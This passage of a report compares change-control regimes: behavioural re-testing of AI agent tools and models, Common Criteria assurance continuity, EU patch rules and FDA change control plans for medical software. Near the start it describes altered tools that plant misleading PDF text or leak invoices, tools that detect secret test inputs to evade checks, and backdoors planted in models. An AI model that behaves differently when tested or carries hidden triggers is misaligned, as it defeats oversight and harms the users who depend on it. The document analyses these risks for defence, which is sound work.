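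The other three changed after a reinstallation. Their developers had used a software kit that accepts a range of versions of one library, and the new installation picked a different version, which altered the error messages. The pin fixed the tool's own version but not those of all its dependencies. Chen and colleagues found no sign of malice in any of the seven cases. Sixteen servers are too few to estimate a rate for the whole ecosystem, but they show that pinning a version does not guarantee the same behaviour. Customers who rent a model also have to rely on the provider's promise that a pinned version name refers to the same weights, because they cannot inspect the weights directly.

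### Testing the behaviour again

If the company cannot see the program, it can still test what the program does. Chen and colleagues propose a method, ProbeID, in which the company sends a tool up to 512 test inputs at approval and stores the answers. Later it sends a random selection of the same inputs and compares the new answers with the old. If they differ by more than a set margin, the agent is not allowed to use the tool. The selection has to be secret, because a malicious tool that recognised the test inputs could answer those as before while changing its other answers.

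Chen and colleagues tried this with an agent on 16 tasks, after replacing some of its tools with altered copies. Wrong values reached the agent in 15 tasks without the tests and in nine with them. The remaining errors came from two tools whose altered copies behaved like the originals on the test inputs. One of these tools worked on data that a user had to create first, and the tests queried data that did not exist. The agent completed every task in both conditions by the benchmark's measure, so a company that monitored only for failed tasks would not have noticed the altered tools.

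For the PDF service, such tests would catch the March update only if somebody had thought to include a file with misleading hidden text. They would not catch a tool that gave the right answers while sending copies of every invoice to a stranger. Testing also means running the tool, which is harmless when it reads a PDF but not when it makes payments. To avoid making 512 real payments, the company would need a test version of the payment service from the bank, and would have to trust that the two versions behave alike.

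Detecting a changed model is also difficult because the same model often answers the same question in different words. Zhou gave identical prompts to nine models from seven providers, with the randomness setting at zero, and measured the share of character positions at which two answers agreed. On average, two answers from the same model agreed at 54% of positions, and answers from different models agreed at 11%. Agreement between answers from the same model varied widely, with Claude Haiku 4.5 matching itself at 99% of positions and Kimi K2.5 at 17%. Zhou's figures imply that for a single comparison, the rates of false alarms and missed substitutions add up to about 43 percentage points at the best cut-off.

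More comparisons make a substituted model easier to detect. If the model would fail the test on a share *p* of prompts, its chance of passing *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Fifty passes with no failures therefore give 99% confidence that *p* is below about 9%, and 200 give the same confidence that it is below 2.3%. Separately, Zhou planted hidden malicious behaviour in three small open models. Ten prompts were enough to detect about 99% of the altered versions, because the alteration had also changed their ordinary answers. Zhou leaves open whether subtler methods would escape detection.

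The formula gives less assurance for an agent that handles money. If the company processes 1,000 invoices a month, 2.3% is 23 invoices. The calculation also holds only if the test prompts resemble the real ones, and an attacker can choose a trigger that no test contains. With a model like Kimi K2.5, even the genuine version would fail too often to produce 200 passes in a row. The company also has to compare new answers with ones it saved at approval, because if it asks the provider to run the model twice today, it may only be comparing the changed model with itself.

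These measures are still worth having. Hashes take little compute and reveal new tools and edited descriptions at once, and repeated tests catch some of the changes in remote services that hashes miss. But if all the hashes match on 1 April, the company knows only that the parts it hashed are the same as on 1 March. If a tool was already leaking invoices when the company approved it, the leak is part of the approved configuration. A tool that runs whatever code the model writes also has the same hash whether that code adds up a column of figures or deletes the ledger.

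A mismatch is just as hard to interpret on its own, because the hash of the harness's code changes whether someone fixes a serious flaw or adds a back door. Somebody has to examine the change and decide which of the old test results still apply.

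## Minor and major changes: how a Common Criteria certificate is kept alive

Under the Common Criteria, the developer makes the first judgement about which old results still apply, and the certification body checks it. The procedures for this are called *assurance continuity*. Their rationale is that most of what a laboratory learned about version 7.2.1 of a firewall is probably still true of 7.2.2, so repeating the whole evaluation would be wasteful.

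The CCRA countries issued the first version of these rules in February 2004. The current version, on the Common Criteria's *Publications* page, is 3.1 of 29 February 2024. The Common Criteria Development Board (CCDB) maintains it, and the official Japanese translation is CCDB's *保証継続* ("assurance continuity", 2024). The rules are a minimum, and each country can add to them. Sweden's certification body, for example, bases its own procedures on the February 2024 text.

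### How a developer analyses a change

Suppose the firewall's developer releases version 7.3 with redesigned administrator screens. To keep the certificate, the developer carries out a five-step impact analysis.

1. The developer identifies the *assurance baseline*, which is the certified version together with the evidence behind its certificate. Every later release has to be compared with this baseline and not with the release before it, until a new evaluation sets a new baseline.
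2. The developer describes what has changed in the product and in the *development environment*, which includes the programming tools, the security of the offices and the way the product reaches customers. The description has to make clear what the developer did, but not necessarily how.
3. The developer goes through the certificate's assurance requirements one by one and asks whether the change affects the evidence for each. For a change to the product, the rules suggest nine questions, covering matters such as the security target, the design, the manuals, the tests and the vulnerability analysis. The new screens would not affect the evidence about delivery, because customers still receive the firewall in the same way. They might well affect the design description.
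4. The developer works out how to update each affected document and repeats tests where necessary. If the developer wrote new tests, the report has to name them and state their purpose, but it need not include the test scripts.
5. The developer concludes whether each change is minor or major, and then whether all of them together are.

The *impact analysis report* sets all this out. Its weakness is that the developer is judging its own product and has a commercial interest in calling the change minor. The rules include an explicit assumption that certification bodies have an appropriate level of trust in the developer and its evidence. The certification body reviews the report, usually in discussion with the developer, and makes the final decision. But the report is an argument about the new version, which a laboratory usually hasn't tested.

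### Maintenance, re-evaluation and re-assessment

What happens next depends on whether the change is minor or major. A separate procedure covers products that have not changed at all.

| | Maintenance | Re-evaluation | Re-assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occasion | Minor changes | Major changes | Unchanged product, improved attacks |
| Who does the work | The developer; a laboratory only if the development environment has changed | A laboratory | The laboratory that did the original evaluation |
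| Evidence reused | The whole baseline, with updates | Results for the parts that are still the same | Everything except the vulnerability analysis and, sometimes, the evidence about development |
| Public result | An entry for the new version and a maintenance report | A new certificate and certification report | A re-assessment report, if the sponsor wants one published |

In maintenance, the certification body adds the new version to the existing certificate's entry on its list of certified products instead of issuing a new certificate. The public maintenance report describes the changes and names the affected evidence, but only the developer and the certification body share the full impact analysis. Its conclusions are not among the sections that must be public, so a buyer may learn what changed but not why the changes were considered minor.

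If the developer has changed its development environment, a laboratory carries out a *subset evaluation*, which covers only the affected requirements. For instance, the laboratory might check a new version control system without testing the firewall again.

Under the 2021 edition of the CCRA rules, maintenance could generally continue for two years after certification, although each country could lengthen or shorten the period. Version 3.0 of the rules, CCDB's *保証継続* (2023), removed this limit, and developers can now apply until the original certificate expires. A transition rule keeps the two-year limit for products evaluated under version 3.1 of the Common Criteria, the previous edition. Their developers can start any of the three procedures only within two years of the first certification.

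Another limitation is that maintenance covers only how the developer's changes affect the old evidence, not what attackers have learned since. The longer period makes this more important, because a version added to the list in the certificate's fourth year may depend on a vulnerability analysis that is four years old.

Re-evaluation updates the vulnerability analysis. The laboratory can reuse its results for unchanged parts of the product, and the new certificate becomes the baseline for future changes. A developer who has rebuilt most of the product can go straight to re-evaluation without an impact analysis report. The certification body may also require re-evaluation for reasons unrelated to the changes, such as the age of the certificate.

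### Testing the line on hard cases

A change is *minor* if it affects assurance so little that no independent evaluator needs to repeat any work, apart from a possible subset evaluation. Otherwise, it is *major*. Assurance means the grounds for confidence in the product, and a change's effect on those grounds can be very different from its effect on the product itself.

A small bug fix can be minor or major. Suppose the firewall shows the wrong time on one screen and a programmer corrects a single line of code. The fix is almost certainly minor if that line affects only the screen, but if it also supplies the time for the security log, the laboratory's tests of the log may no longer be valid. CCDB therefore gives no general ruling on bug fixes.

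A widespread change, on the other hand, can leave assurance unaffected. If another company buys the developer and renames the firewall, the change is minor even if the new name appears on every screen and in every manual. A change to the source code of a product certified at EAL1 is also minor, because the laboratory never studied the source code at that level. At EAL4, where it did study part of the code, the same change could affect the evidence. The less a laboratory examined, therefore, the more a developer can alter without going back to it. This is consistent, because the changes don't affect the evidence behind the certificate, but it means buyers can't assume that anyone examined the new code just because a maintained version is listed.

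Suppose the target of evaluation is the firewall software but not the computer it runs on. Moving the software to a new computer is probably a minor change if the interface between the two stays the same, and probably a major one if the interface changes. This treats the interface as the only way the computer can affect the software's security. That is usually a fair approximation, but the Spectre flaws, made public in 2018, showed that processors can leak secrets through timing effects that are not part of their documented interfaces.

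Several minor changes can also add up to a major one. In an invented example, one release of the firewall starts recording the exact text of failed login attempts in a log file, and a later release lets administrators read that log in a web browser. Each change looks harmless, but together they may let an attacker type code into the login box and have it run in the administrator's browser. The 2021 rules already listed such combinations as major changes. Version 3.1 adds, in its description of maintenance, that a series of maintained minor changes requires re-evaluation if their effects compound. It doesn't specify how many changes trigger re-evaluation, so the rule works only if the developer or the certification body notices the combination.

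Some changes are major for purely formal reasons. If a protection profile requires exact conformance, as profiles in the US scheme do, even an editorial correction to the security objectives in the security target counts as major.

### Why there is no fixed method

According to the CCRA, there is no fixed method for telling minor changes from major ones because nobody can predict every change to every product. The hard cases suggest another reason, that the answer depends on facts outside the change. The same edited line of code may be minor at EAL1 and major at EAL4, or minor on its own and major when combined with the changes in last year's release. A method that counted modified lines or components would miss both differences.

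The drawback is that two certification bodies may classify the same change differently. The rules simply assume that there is some way to keep their decisions consistent. Each body records its reasons, and a committee of the recognition arrangement may use these to compare decisions.

European officials have tried to narrow the differences by collecting examples. *Assurance Continuity Practical Cases for Smart Cards and similar devices*, from the Joint Interpretation Library (JIL) of European certification bodies, gives examples for smart cards, and ENISA's *Guidelines on assurance continuity* (2025) offers scenarios for certified products in general. Both concentrate on vulnerability assessment. Worked examples help with changes that resemble earlier ones, as most changes submitted by firewall and smart card developers probably do.

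When the invoice agent installed a skill on 11 March, someone following the third step would have had to trace which test results the skill affected. A firewall's design documents show which components depend on which, but the skill's text goes into the model's input with everything else, so it is hard to rule out an effect on the result of any earlier test of the agent's behaviour. A cautious certification body would have to treat nearly every new skill as a major change, and the agent can install one much faster than anyone can write an impact analysis.

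The update to the PDF service would probably be classed as minor. If the service is outside the target of evaluation and its interface is unchanged, the update looks much like the firewall's new computer. Yet this update could lead the agent to send a payment to a fraudster, because the agent acts on the content of the service's answers, not just their format. The company would not have filed a report anyway, since it did not know about the update.

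### The European definitions

In December 2025, the European Commission added the distinction between minor and major changes to the rules of the EU scheme, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024). A minor change does not adversely affect the assurance expressed in the certificate, while a major change may. Both kinds can concern the product or its environment.

These definitions refer to the effect on assurance, whereas the international ones refer to the work an evaluator would have to repeat. The two approaches should usually give the same result. Read literally, though, the European definitions of minor and major changes overlap, because a harmless change that nobody has shown to be harmless fits both. The certification body decides such cases based on the impact analysis, so in practice a developer who wants maintenance has to make a convincing case that the change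 does no harm.

The clearest difference is that the Commission gives fixing an exploitable vulnerability as an example of a major change, while the international rules leave open whether any bug fix is major or minor. Such fixes are unpredictable, which is one good argument for the European rule. Another is that the certificate depends on the laboratory's finding that an attacker of the expected strength could not break the product in its intended surroundings. An exploitable vulnerability means that this finding was wrong or is now outdated, so the laboratory has a reason to look again even if the fix is one line long. The example is in the regulation's preamble, not in the definition, so certification bodies may have some room to treat a particular fix as minor.

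In other respects the amendment brings Europe closer to the international rules. The preamble includes the cumulative rule and, like version 3.1, treats weaker protection of a development site as a major change if it could affect the product's secure development or production. Under the original regulation, the certification body issued a new certificate for every modified version, with an expiry date no later than the old one. For a minor change, it now adds a maintenance report to the existing certification report instead.

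### When the product stays the same and attackers improve

A certificate can lose its value without any change to the product. Evaluators rate an attack by what it requires, including time, expertise and equipment. A laboratory may know of a weakness in the firewall and accept it as residual because using it would take a specialist several months. If somebody then publishes a tool that does the same work in an afternoon, the weakness may become exploitable.

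In this case the sponsor, usually the certificate holder, asks for a re-assessment, and the laboratory reopens the vulnerability analysis at the level originally claimed. It starts from its old list of potential vulnerabilities, revises the ratings and may try new attacks on the residual ones. It also searches public sources for attacks that did not exist before. It reopens the development evidence only if the developer cannot show that the evidence is still valid.

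The security target's description of the threats does not change. The laboratory can therefore consider a new way of stealing the firewall's administrator password if the security target covers password theft, but it cannot consider a type of threat that the document omits.

The effect on the certificate depends on the result and on whether the sponsor publishes it:

| | Sponsor publishes the report | Sponsor does not publish it |
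|---|---|---|
| Product still reaches the claimed level of resistance | Certificate's validity is longer | No change |
| Product no longer reaches it | Validity stays the same, but the level the product did reach must be public | Certificate moves to the archive |

So a product can fail re-assessment and keep its certificate, as long as the sponsor discloses the failure. This gives sponsors a reason to be open, but a buyer who checks only the expiry date will not notice the problem. Under the stricter EU scheme, the certification body withdraws the certificate after a failed re-assessment and may issue a new one with a different scope. If the product passes, the body confirms the certificate or replaces it with one that expires later. The report goes to ENISA for publication in either case.

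The larger difficulty is getting a re-assessment started. Under the international rules, the sponsor starts the process, but may see little point in paying for a test that could lead to the loss of the certificate. In Europe, the certification body can also open a review itself if it has a good reason.

### Do AI attackers make certificates stale?

In *Certifying Ghosts* (July 2026), Mayoral-Vilches argues that AI has made this kind of ageing normal. The author works for Alias Robotics and tests one of its products, the Robot Immune System, as part of the proposed remedy. The paper is about the EU's Cyber Resilience Act and does not discuss the Common Criteria. The Act sets security requirements for products with digital elements and applies in full from December 2027.

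The Act requires a product to be free of known exploitable vulnerabilities when it goes on sale, in light of a risk assessment. Mayoral-Vilches argues that this condition made sense when finding flaws took scarce experts, because the flaws known on the day of sale were then roughly those that attackers could find soon afterwards. This is less true now that AI agents have made the search cheap. In the final of a US government competition in August 2025, automated systems searched 54 million lines of code and found 18 real, previously unknown flaws, at about $152 per task. A flaw unknown at the assessment may turn up a week later, but the Act does not require a new assessment because the manufacturer has not substantially modified the product.

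The paper's main statistics come from a public dataset of 3,549 vulnerabilities matched with exploits. The median time between disclosure of a flaw and its first known exploit fell from 771 days in 2018 to zero in 2025. Mayoral-Vilches acknowledges that the dataset includes only exploited flaws, now under 1% of all those published, and that most of the fall happened before capable AI agents existed. The dataset also records dates by the day, so some short intervals round down to zero.

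These figures are strong evidence that developers have to release patches faster. They are much weaker evidence that certificates become outdated faster, because they measure time from when a flaw becomes public. Supporting the second claim would require data on how many undisclosed flaws AI tools find in products that recently passed an assessment, and how that number is changing. The competition result and the 38 vulnerabilities that AI found in a robotic lawn mower offer some support, but neither involved a product with a recent certificate.

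To support its remedy, the paper reports tests on a humanoid robot and the lawn mower. With the Robot Immune System installed, an AI attacker completed 14% of its objectives against the humanoid, down from 79%, and 8% against the lawn mower, down from 75%. The results suggest that an active defence helps, although it would be good to have similar results from someone who does not sell the product. They do not establish the paper's broader conclusion that conformity should become a continuous process run by AI agents. Mayoral-Vilches concedes that a defending agent could itself be attacked.

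The paper also overstates its case when it describes a certificate as false soon after someone signs it. A Common Criteria certificate records past findings, which stay true but become a worse guide to what an attacker can do today. The Common Criteria already has a procedure for updating the certificate, whereas Mayoral-Vilches finds none in the Act.

One of the paper's recommendations would nevertheless improve that procedure, and it does not depend on anybody's product. Mayoral-Vilches wants major changes in the threat environment to reopen an assessment automatically. For instance, a certification body could require all certified firewalls to be re-assessed within a set number of months after a much stronger attack tool is released. Somebody would have to decide which tools qualify, and laboratories would have to handle many requests at once, but this still seems better than waiting for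 sponsors to volunteer for re-assessment.

### Patches under a process evaluated beforehand

If attackers use a flaw on the day it becomes public, customers cannot wait months for a re-evaluation. Under Annex IV.4 of the EU scheme's 2024 regulation, a developer can have its *patch management procedure* evaluated together with the product, so that customers do not have to choose between a patched product and a certified one.

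The procedure consists of the process for developing and releasing patches, the technical mechanism that installs them, and the activities for evaluating how well the mechanism works. The laboratory checks that the developer built the mechanism as described and that it performs as claimed. It also checks that the parts that can be patched separately are isolated well enough that changing them does not affect the security of the target of evaluation. The certification report gives the outcome.

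Once the product is certified, the developer can release patches under this procedure in three situations. In each, the developer must act within five working days.

| What the patch concerns | What the certificate holder must do | What happens to the certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Functions outside the target of evaluation | Report the patch to the certification body | Nothing |
| A minor change determined in advance | Submit the patch to the laboratory for review | The certification body takes appropriate action on a new version of the certificate and updates its report |
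| A confirmed vulnerability with critical effects on the product's security | Submit the patch to the laboratory for re-evaluation | The certification body starts the related certification work |

The European Commission states that a certificate holder may deploy a patch for a critical vulnerability while the re-evaluation is going on, so customers can receive the fix before any laboratory has examined it. That order seems right, since installing the patch is usually the safer choice, but the certificate's evidence doesn't cover the patched version until the re-evaluation is finished. The regulation also requires products sold with reference to a certificate to be strictly identical to the certified one, so a developer would have to be careful about how it advertises the patched version.

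If a fix is a major change and the flaw has no critical effects, the developer has to go through the slower, ordinary review. The delay can be risky because a flaw can be exploitable without being critical, and attackers often combine several lesser flaws. Developers also have a reason to rate a flaw as critical so that they can ship the fix sooner, though this is at least safer than underrating it.

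The laboratory evaluates beforehand how the developer makes and delivers patches, not the patches themselves. A good process makes a bad patch less likely but does not rule one out, so in two of the three situations the patch still goes to the laboratory afterwards. The exception is a patch outside the target of evaluation, where security depends on the isolation that the laboratory checked at the start.

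The provision for minor changes comes closest to approving changes before the developer makes them. For example, a firewall developer might agree in advance to update the list of known malicious addresses every week, and then send each update to the laboratory for review. But Annex IV.4 does not specify how precisely the developer must describe such a change, or how much variation one description can cover.

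## Changes approved in advance: the FDA's predetermined change control plans

The European scheme doesn't specify how precisely a developer must describe a change it wants to agree in advance. The FDA gives medical device manufacturers far more detailed guidance. In a *predetermined change control plan* (PCCP), a manufacturer lists the changes it expects to make to a device, how it will make and test each one, and what results each must achieve. Once the FDA has authorised the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without another application, as long as it follows the plan.

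Suppose a company makes software that examines X-rays of adults' wrists and flags probable fractures so that a radiologist reads those images first. The company wants to retrain the software's model every year on newly collected X-rays. Without a predetermined change control plan, it might need a new 510(k) every year. The plan lets the FDA judge the retraining procedure once, before any of the retrained models exist.

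### From discussion paper to statute

The FDA proposed these plans in April 2019, in a discussion paper on medical software that uses machine learning. The agency developed the idea in an action plan in January 2021. In December 2022, Congress gave the plans an explicit legal basis by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act.

The FDA published draft guidance for AI-enabled devices in April 2023 and a final version in December 2024. In its notice of the final version, the FDA said it had clarified several points in response to public comments, including what manufacturers should tell users and how they should monitor devices on the market. The current version dates from 18 August 2025, according to the law firm Knobbe Martens. It keeps the three-part plan of the 2024 text. It also has a decision flowchart and example scenarios, as the 2024 text did (Brown and Szewczyk,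 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

The guidance is advice, and a manufacturer may take another approach that satisfies the law. Plans are optional too, so a manufacturer can still apply separately for each change.

### What section 515C allows

Under the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs § 360e–4*, a change that is consistent with an authorised plan requires no supplement for an approved device and no new 510(k) for a cleared one. The FDA may authorise a plan only if the device "remains safe and effective without any change", so a manufacturer cannot offer an inadequate device and promise to fix it with a later update. A cleared device must also remain substantially equivalent to its *predicate*, the earlier device that the manufacturer compared it with.

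Read literally, the safety condition applies only to the device as it is now, before the changes. The FDA goes further in its guidance, stating that it must reach a favourable decision about the device and each planned change before it authorises a plan.

Section 515C covers every type of device, with or without AI. FDA staff said in a January 2025 webinar, *Final Guidance* (2025), that the section needs no further rules to take effect, so manufacturers can already submit plans for any device. The section does not mention the De Novo route for new kinds of device. For devices on that route, the FDA relies on its existing powers and expects to impose special requirements on the new category, which may include requirements for the plan itself.

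### The list of changes

In the December 2024 text, the FDA calls the first part of a plan the *description of modifications*. This part lists each planned change, the reason for it and how the changed device should perform. The wrist software's plan might list two changes: yearly retraining on X-rays of adults to find more fractures, and support for additional X-ray machines whose images meet a stated standard.

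An entry such as "improve the model as new data becomes available" would be too vague, because nobody could tell whether a particular change fell within it. The FDA recommends listing a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test, but sets no maximum. The list should also state how often updates are expected, whether they will be automatic, and whether every customer will receive the same ones.

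### The protocol for making and testing a change

The second part, the *modification protocol*, sets out how the manufacturer will develop, test and release each change. It has four components, which the wrist company might fill in as follows.

| Component | What the manufacturer decides in advance | Wrist software |
|---|---|---|
| Data management | How to collect and label new data, and how to keep test data away from the developers | Three radiologists decide whether each X-ray shows a fracture; the test images come from hospitals that supplied no training data |
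| Retraining | What triggers it and which parts of the model may change | Every January; the model's weights may change but not its architecture |
| Performance evaluation | Measures, statistical methods and pass marks | Minimum values for fractures found and for healthy wrists left unflagged |
| Update procedure | How to install the update, inform users and monitor the results | A hospital technician installs it after reading the release notes, and can restore the old version |

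Separating the test data matters because developers who have seen the test images can, even unintentionally, adjust the model to do well on those particular images. The labels matter as much, because if the radiologists miss a fracture, the software may count as correct for missing it too. The FDA therefore asks manufacturers to justify their *reference standard*, the method for deciding what each image shows.

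The FDA recommends comparing a new model with both the original device and the most recent version. If each model only had to come within one percentage point of its predecessor's result, five passing updates could leave the software five points worse than the version the FDA reviewed. The Common Criteria deals with the same problem by comparing each release with the certified baseline.

The protocol should also state that if a test fails, the manufacturer will record the failure and not release the change. However, if the manufacturer investigates and finds that the cause had nothing to do with the plan, it may repeat the test.

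### Testing a retrained model

Suppose the wrist plan sets a pass mark for *sensitivity*, the share of real fractures that the software flags. The lower end of the 95% confidence interval must be at least 0.88. The company tests each retrained model on 500 X-rays that show a fracture. If the model flags a share *p* of *n* such X-rays, a common formula for the lower bound is:

lower bound = *p* − 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

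The square root estimates how much *p* would vary from one test set to another, and 1.96 is the multiplier for a two-sided 95% interval. Two retrained models give these results:

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Fractures found | 460 of 500 | 450 of 500 |
| *p* | 0.920 | 0.900 |
| √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) | √(0.920 × 0.080/500) = 0.0121 | √(0.900 × 0.100/500) = 0.0134 |
| Lower bound | 0.920 − 1.96 × 0.0121 = 0.896 | 0.900 − 1.96 × 0.0134 = 0.874 |
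| Result | Pass | Fail |

Under the plan, the company can release the first model without asking the FDA, but not the second. The second model found 90% of the fractures in the test, but with only 500 cases, its true sensitivity could still be below 88%.

The rule puts the burden of proof on the manufacturer. A model whose true sensitivity is 0.90 would pass this test only a little over a third of the time. The manufacturer could improve its chances by collecting more data. A model that found 1,800 of 2,000 fractures would have a lower bound of 0.887 and pass.

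The plan also has to name the formula for the confidence bound. A model that finds 453 fractures has a bound of 0.880 by the formula above and barely passes. Another standard method, the Wilson interval, gives 0.877 for the same result, so the model would fail. If the plan specified only "a 95% confidence bound", the company could choose the method after seeing the result.

Repeated attempts can have a similar effect. A model with a true sensitivity of 0.88 has about a 4% chance of passing. If the company trained ten such models and tested each on 500 fresh cases, the chance that at least one passed would be about a third. The FDA asks manufacturers how they will prevent bias if they reuse test data. A good answer for the wrist software would limit how many candidates the company may test each year.

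The plan needs a pass mark for *specificity*, the share of X-rays without a fracture that the software leaves unflagged, as well as one for sensitivity. Otherwise, software that flagged every X-ray would pass by finding all 500 fractures, even though it would be useless. An overall figure can also hide poor results for some patients. For example, the 460 fractures found could include only 30 of the 50 in people over 80. The FDA therefore asks which high-risk groups the manufacturer will evaluate separately.

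### The effects of changes on one another

The third part of a plan is the *impact assessment*, which covers the benefits and risks of the changes and how the protocol controls the risks. For each change, the manufacturer compares the device with only that change to the unmodified device. It then considers how the changes might affect one another and what would happen if all of them were made.

For the wrist software, suppose one of the additional X-ray machines is portable and produces noisier images. The software passes its test on those images in March. The following January the company retrains the software, mostly on sharp images from fixed machines, and the new version does worse on images from the portable one. In a careful impact assessment, the company would anticipate this and require every retrained version to pass on images from both kinds of machine.

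The impact assessment resembles the impact analysis report in the Common Criteria, but a Common Criteria developer describes a change that already exists in code. A manufacturer with a change control plan has to predict the effects of models that nobody has trained yet. It will probably miss some, so much depends on how well the protocol's tests catch the effects it didn't predict.

### Which changes qualify

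A plan covers only changes that would otherwise need a new application. The FDA gives three types of change that may be suitable for AI-enabled devices:

- better measured performance after retraining on the same type of input
- new sources of input, such as another make of scanner, or limited additions, such as the patient's age
- adaptation to a particular group of patients within the population for which the FDA authorised the device

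Each change must maintain or improve the device's safety or effectiveness. Some changes may be acceptable for one device but too risky for another, and the FDA encourages manufacturers to consult it before applying.

The device must also stay within its *intended use*, its general purpose. If the wrist company wanted to detect arthritis as well, it would have to apply again. In general, changes should stay within the *indications for use* too, which specify the condition and the patients the device is for. Extending the wrist software to children would change the indications. Children's bones have growth plates, which can look like fractures on an X-ray, so the company could learn little from tests on adults about how the software would perform on children. The FDA considers most changes to the indications too difficult to judge in advance, though it may accept some, such as use with an additional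 compatible device.

The guidance includes invented devices that show where the limits are.

| Device | Covered by its plan | Needs a new application |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm for patients in intensive care | Fewer false alarms, with sensitivity inside a set margin | Predicting that a patient will become unstable |
| Analysis of skin lesions | Smartphones whose cameras meet a minimum standard | A heat-sensing camera; a version for patients |
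| Check of feeding tubes on chest X-rays | Finding more misplaced tubes; more X-ray machines | Detecting collapsed lungs on the same X-rays |
| Shoulder ultrasound for adults and children | More accurate detection of abnormalities | Claiming better performance in a subgroup of children |

In the intensive care example, the manufacturer retrains the model to detect instability better and discovers that the new model can also predict it. The plan contains no method for testing predictions, so the manufacturer has to apply again before advertising the new ability. In the ultrasound example, the FDA had already authorised the device for children, so the new claim falls within the indications. The manufacturer still needs a new application because the plan did not list the change.

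This strictness will delay some good updates, but it is sensible because the FDA never assessed the evidence behind these claims or agreed how to test them. If manufacturers could add any improvement they came across, the plan would become a general permission to change the device.

### Automatic and local updates

An update is *manual* if a person has to supply something, review the result or decide whether to go ahead, and *automatic* if software makes the change without a person's involvement. The FDA will consider plans for automatic updates but regards them as more complex, and suggests that manufacturers limit how far the model may change.

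Besides retraining itself, an automatic version of the wrist software would need correct labels for the new images and a way to run the acceptance test and reject a bad model. It could take the labels from radiologists' reports, but the radiologists would have seen the software's flags before writing them. If they tended to accept the software's mistakes, the model would learn those mistakes again, and the test might not reveal them.

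Manufacturers also choose between *global* updates, which are the same for all customers, and *local* updates, which adapt the device to a particular hospital or patient. For local updates, the manufacturer should explain in the plan which local conditions justify the difference. In a hypothetical example from the FDA, the maker of software that recommends ventilator settings retrains the model for patients with a particular condition and installs the new version only at the sites where it applies.

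Local updates are harder to test because each site has fewer cases. If a hospital had 60 X-rays with fractures to test its own version of the wrist software, the model would need to find 57 of them (95%) to reach a lower bound of 0.88 by the formula above. With 500 cases, it would need to find about 91%. A company serving 200 hospitals could also end up with 200 versions to monitor. Pooling cases from several hospitals would make the test larger, but the result might not hold at the hospital the company adapted the model for.

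### What users learn about the changes

The labelling, which includes the instructions for use, should state that the device uses machine learning and has an authorised plan, so that users know they may have to install updates that could change how the device performs. Once the manufacturer has made a change, the labelling should describe it, summarise the current performance and the data behind it, and explain how users will hear about updates. It should not describe planned changes before the manufacturer makes them, because a radiologist might rely on an ability the software lacks.

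The FDA also recommends a public summary of the plan when it authorises the device. The summary should cover the planned changes, the tests and the results required, though manufacturers can leave out trade secrets. Such a summary is more informative than a Common Criteria maintenance report, which may not explain why the certification body accepted a change. A hospital could read the wrist software's pass mark before buying the software and compare later results with that mark.

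Some matters that users would care about appear in the guidance only as questions for the manufacturer to consider. They include whether a hospital can refuse an update, and whether the manufacturer will run old images through the new model and report any results that change.

### Who checks the results

A manufacturer with a plan must produce the evidence that the FDA would otherwise review before a significant change, but keeps it in its own records. If the manufacturer later applies for a change outside the plan, it should summarise the updates it has made. The FDA uses the summary to understand how the device now works and does not intend to reassess whether those updates were adequate. Under the EU's patch procedure, by contrast, a laboratory examines patches to the certified part of a product, even if customers have already installed them.

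The FDA relies instead on the manufacturer's *quality system*, its procedures for controlling design, production and records. For a device that needs premarket approval, the FDA must refuse the plan if the manufacturing does not meet the agency's quality rules. The safeguard is weaker for a 510(k), the route most devices take, because the FDA may refuse the plan only if the failure to meet those rules could pose a serious risk to health.

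A precise plan reduces the need for trust, because an inspector can later check the records to see whether the wrist model found 460 fractures. But the inspector would come after the update, and a company that tested ten models might keep a record of only one. The European procedure checks individual changes better, though it would cost more and require enough qualified laboratories.

### Departing from the plan

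A manufacturer can use its plan for a change only if the plan lists the change and the manufacturer has followed the protocol, including meeting the pass marks. It then documents the change and releases it. If either condition is not met, the ordinary rules apply, and these usually require a new application.

The ventilator example shows how strict the second condition is. The manufacturer retrains its model for the patient group named in the plan but has to use a different reference standard from the one in the protocol. The manufacturer still has to apply to the FDA, even though the plan lists the change and even if the new model is excellent. Changing the reference standard changes what a passing result means, so the FDA's earlier decision no longer covers the change.

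The FDA generally considers a device that departs from its plan to be *adulterated* (which does not imply contamination here) and *misbranded*. Selling such a device is illegal, and the agency may seize it or ask a court to stop the sales. A manufacturer can skip a listed change, or submit a new application for it, without breaching the plan.

Changing the plan also generally requires a new application, since lowering a pass mark could affect safety as much as changing the device. The authorisation letter gives the plan's title and version number so that both sides know which text applies. If the manufacturer significantly changes the device outside the plan, it must get the plan authorised again with the changed device. If the FDA and the manufacturer cannot agree on a plan during the original review, the manufacturer can withdraw the plan and still obtain authorisation for the device.

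### The comparison device for later applications

Change control plans complicate the 510(k) route because the device that a competitor cites as its predicate may have changed since the FDA cleared it. Suppose the FDA clears version 1.0 of the wrist software in 2027, and the company releases versions 1.1 and 1.2 under its plan. If a competitor applies with a similar product in 2029, Section 515C allows it to compare that product only with version 1.0, the version cleared before any changes under the plan.

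This rule keeps versions that the FDA has not reviewed from becoming the standard for other companies' products. Without it, a competitor could cite version 1.2 as its predicate and change its own device further under its own plan, and a third company could then cite that changed device. But under the rule, the competitor has to match an older and possibly less accurate version, which hospitals may no longer use.

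The restriction ends if the first company later obtains a new 510(k) for a device that includes the changes, and that device can then serve as a predicate. When the FDA reviews such an application, it does not intend to re-examine whether the earlier changes were adequate. It does look at the device's current characteristics and performance, but the manufacturer's own tests under the plan may still be the main evidence for those changes.

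### The international regulators' version

In August 2026, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), through which national regulators try to align their rules, finalised a similar scheme. Its *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026) applies to all software that counts as a medical device, whether or not it uses AI, so it is broader than the FDA's AI guidance but narrower than section 515C, which also covers hardware. The document creates no legal requirements, and each country decides whether to accept such plans.

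The document has five principles. A plan should be *focused and bounded*, limited to specific changes within the device's original intended use. It should be *risk-based* and *evidence-based*, with evidence throughout the device's life that the benefits outweigh the risks. It should be *transparent* to users and regulators, and take a *total product lifecycle perspective*, drawing on new data and users' experience for as long as the device is in use. The IMDRF cites an earlier statement, MHRA's *Predetermined Change Control Plans for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*, in which American, Canadian and British regulators agreed on five principles for machine-learning devices.

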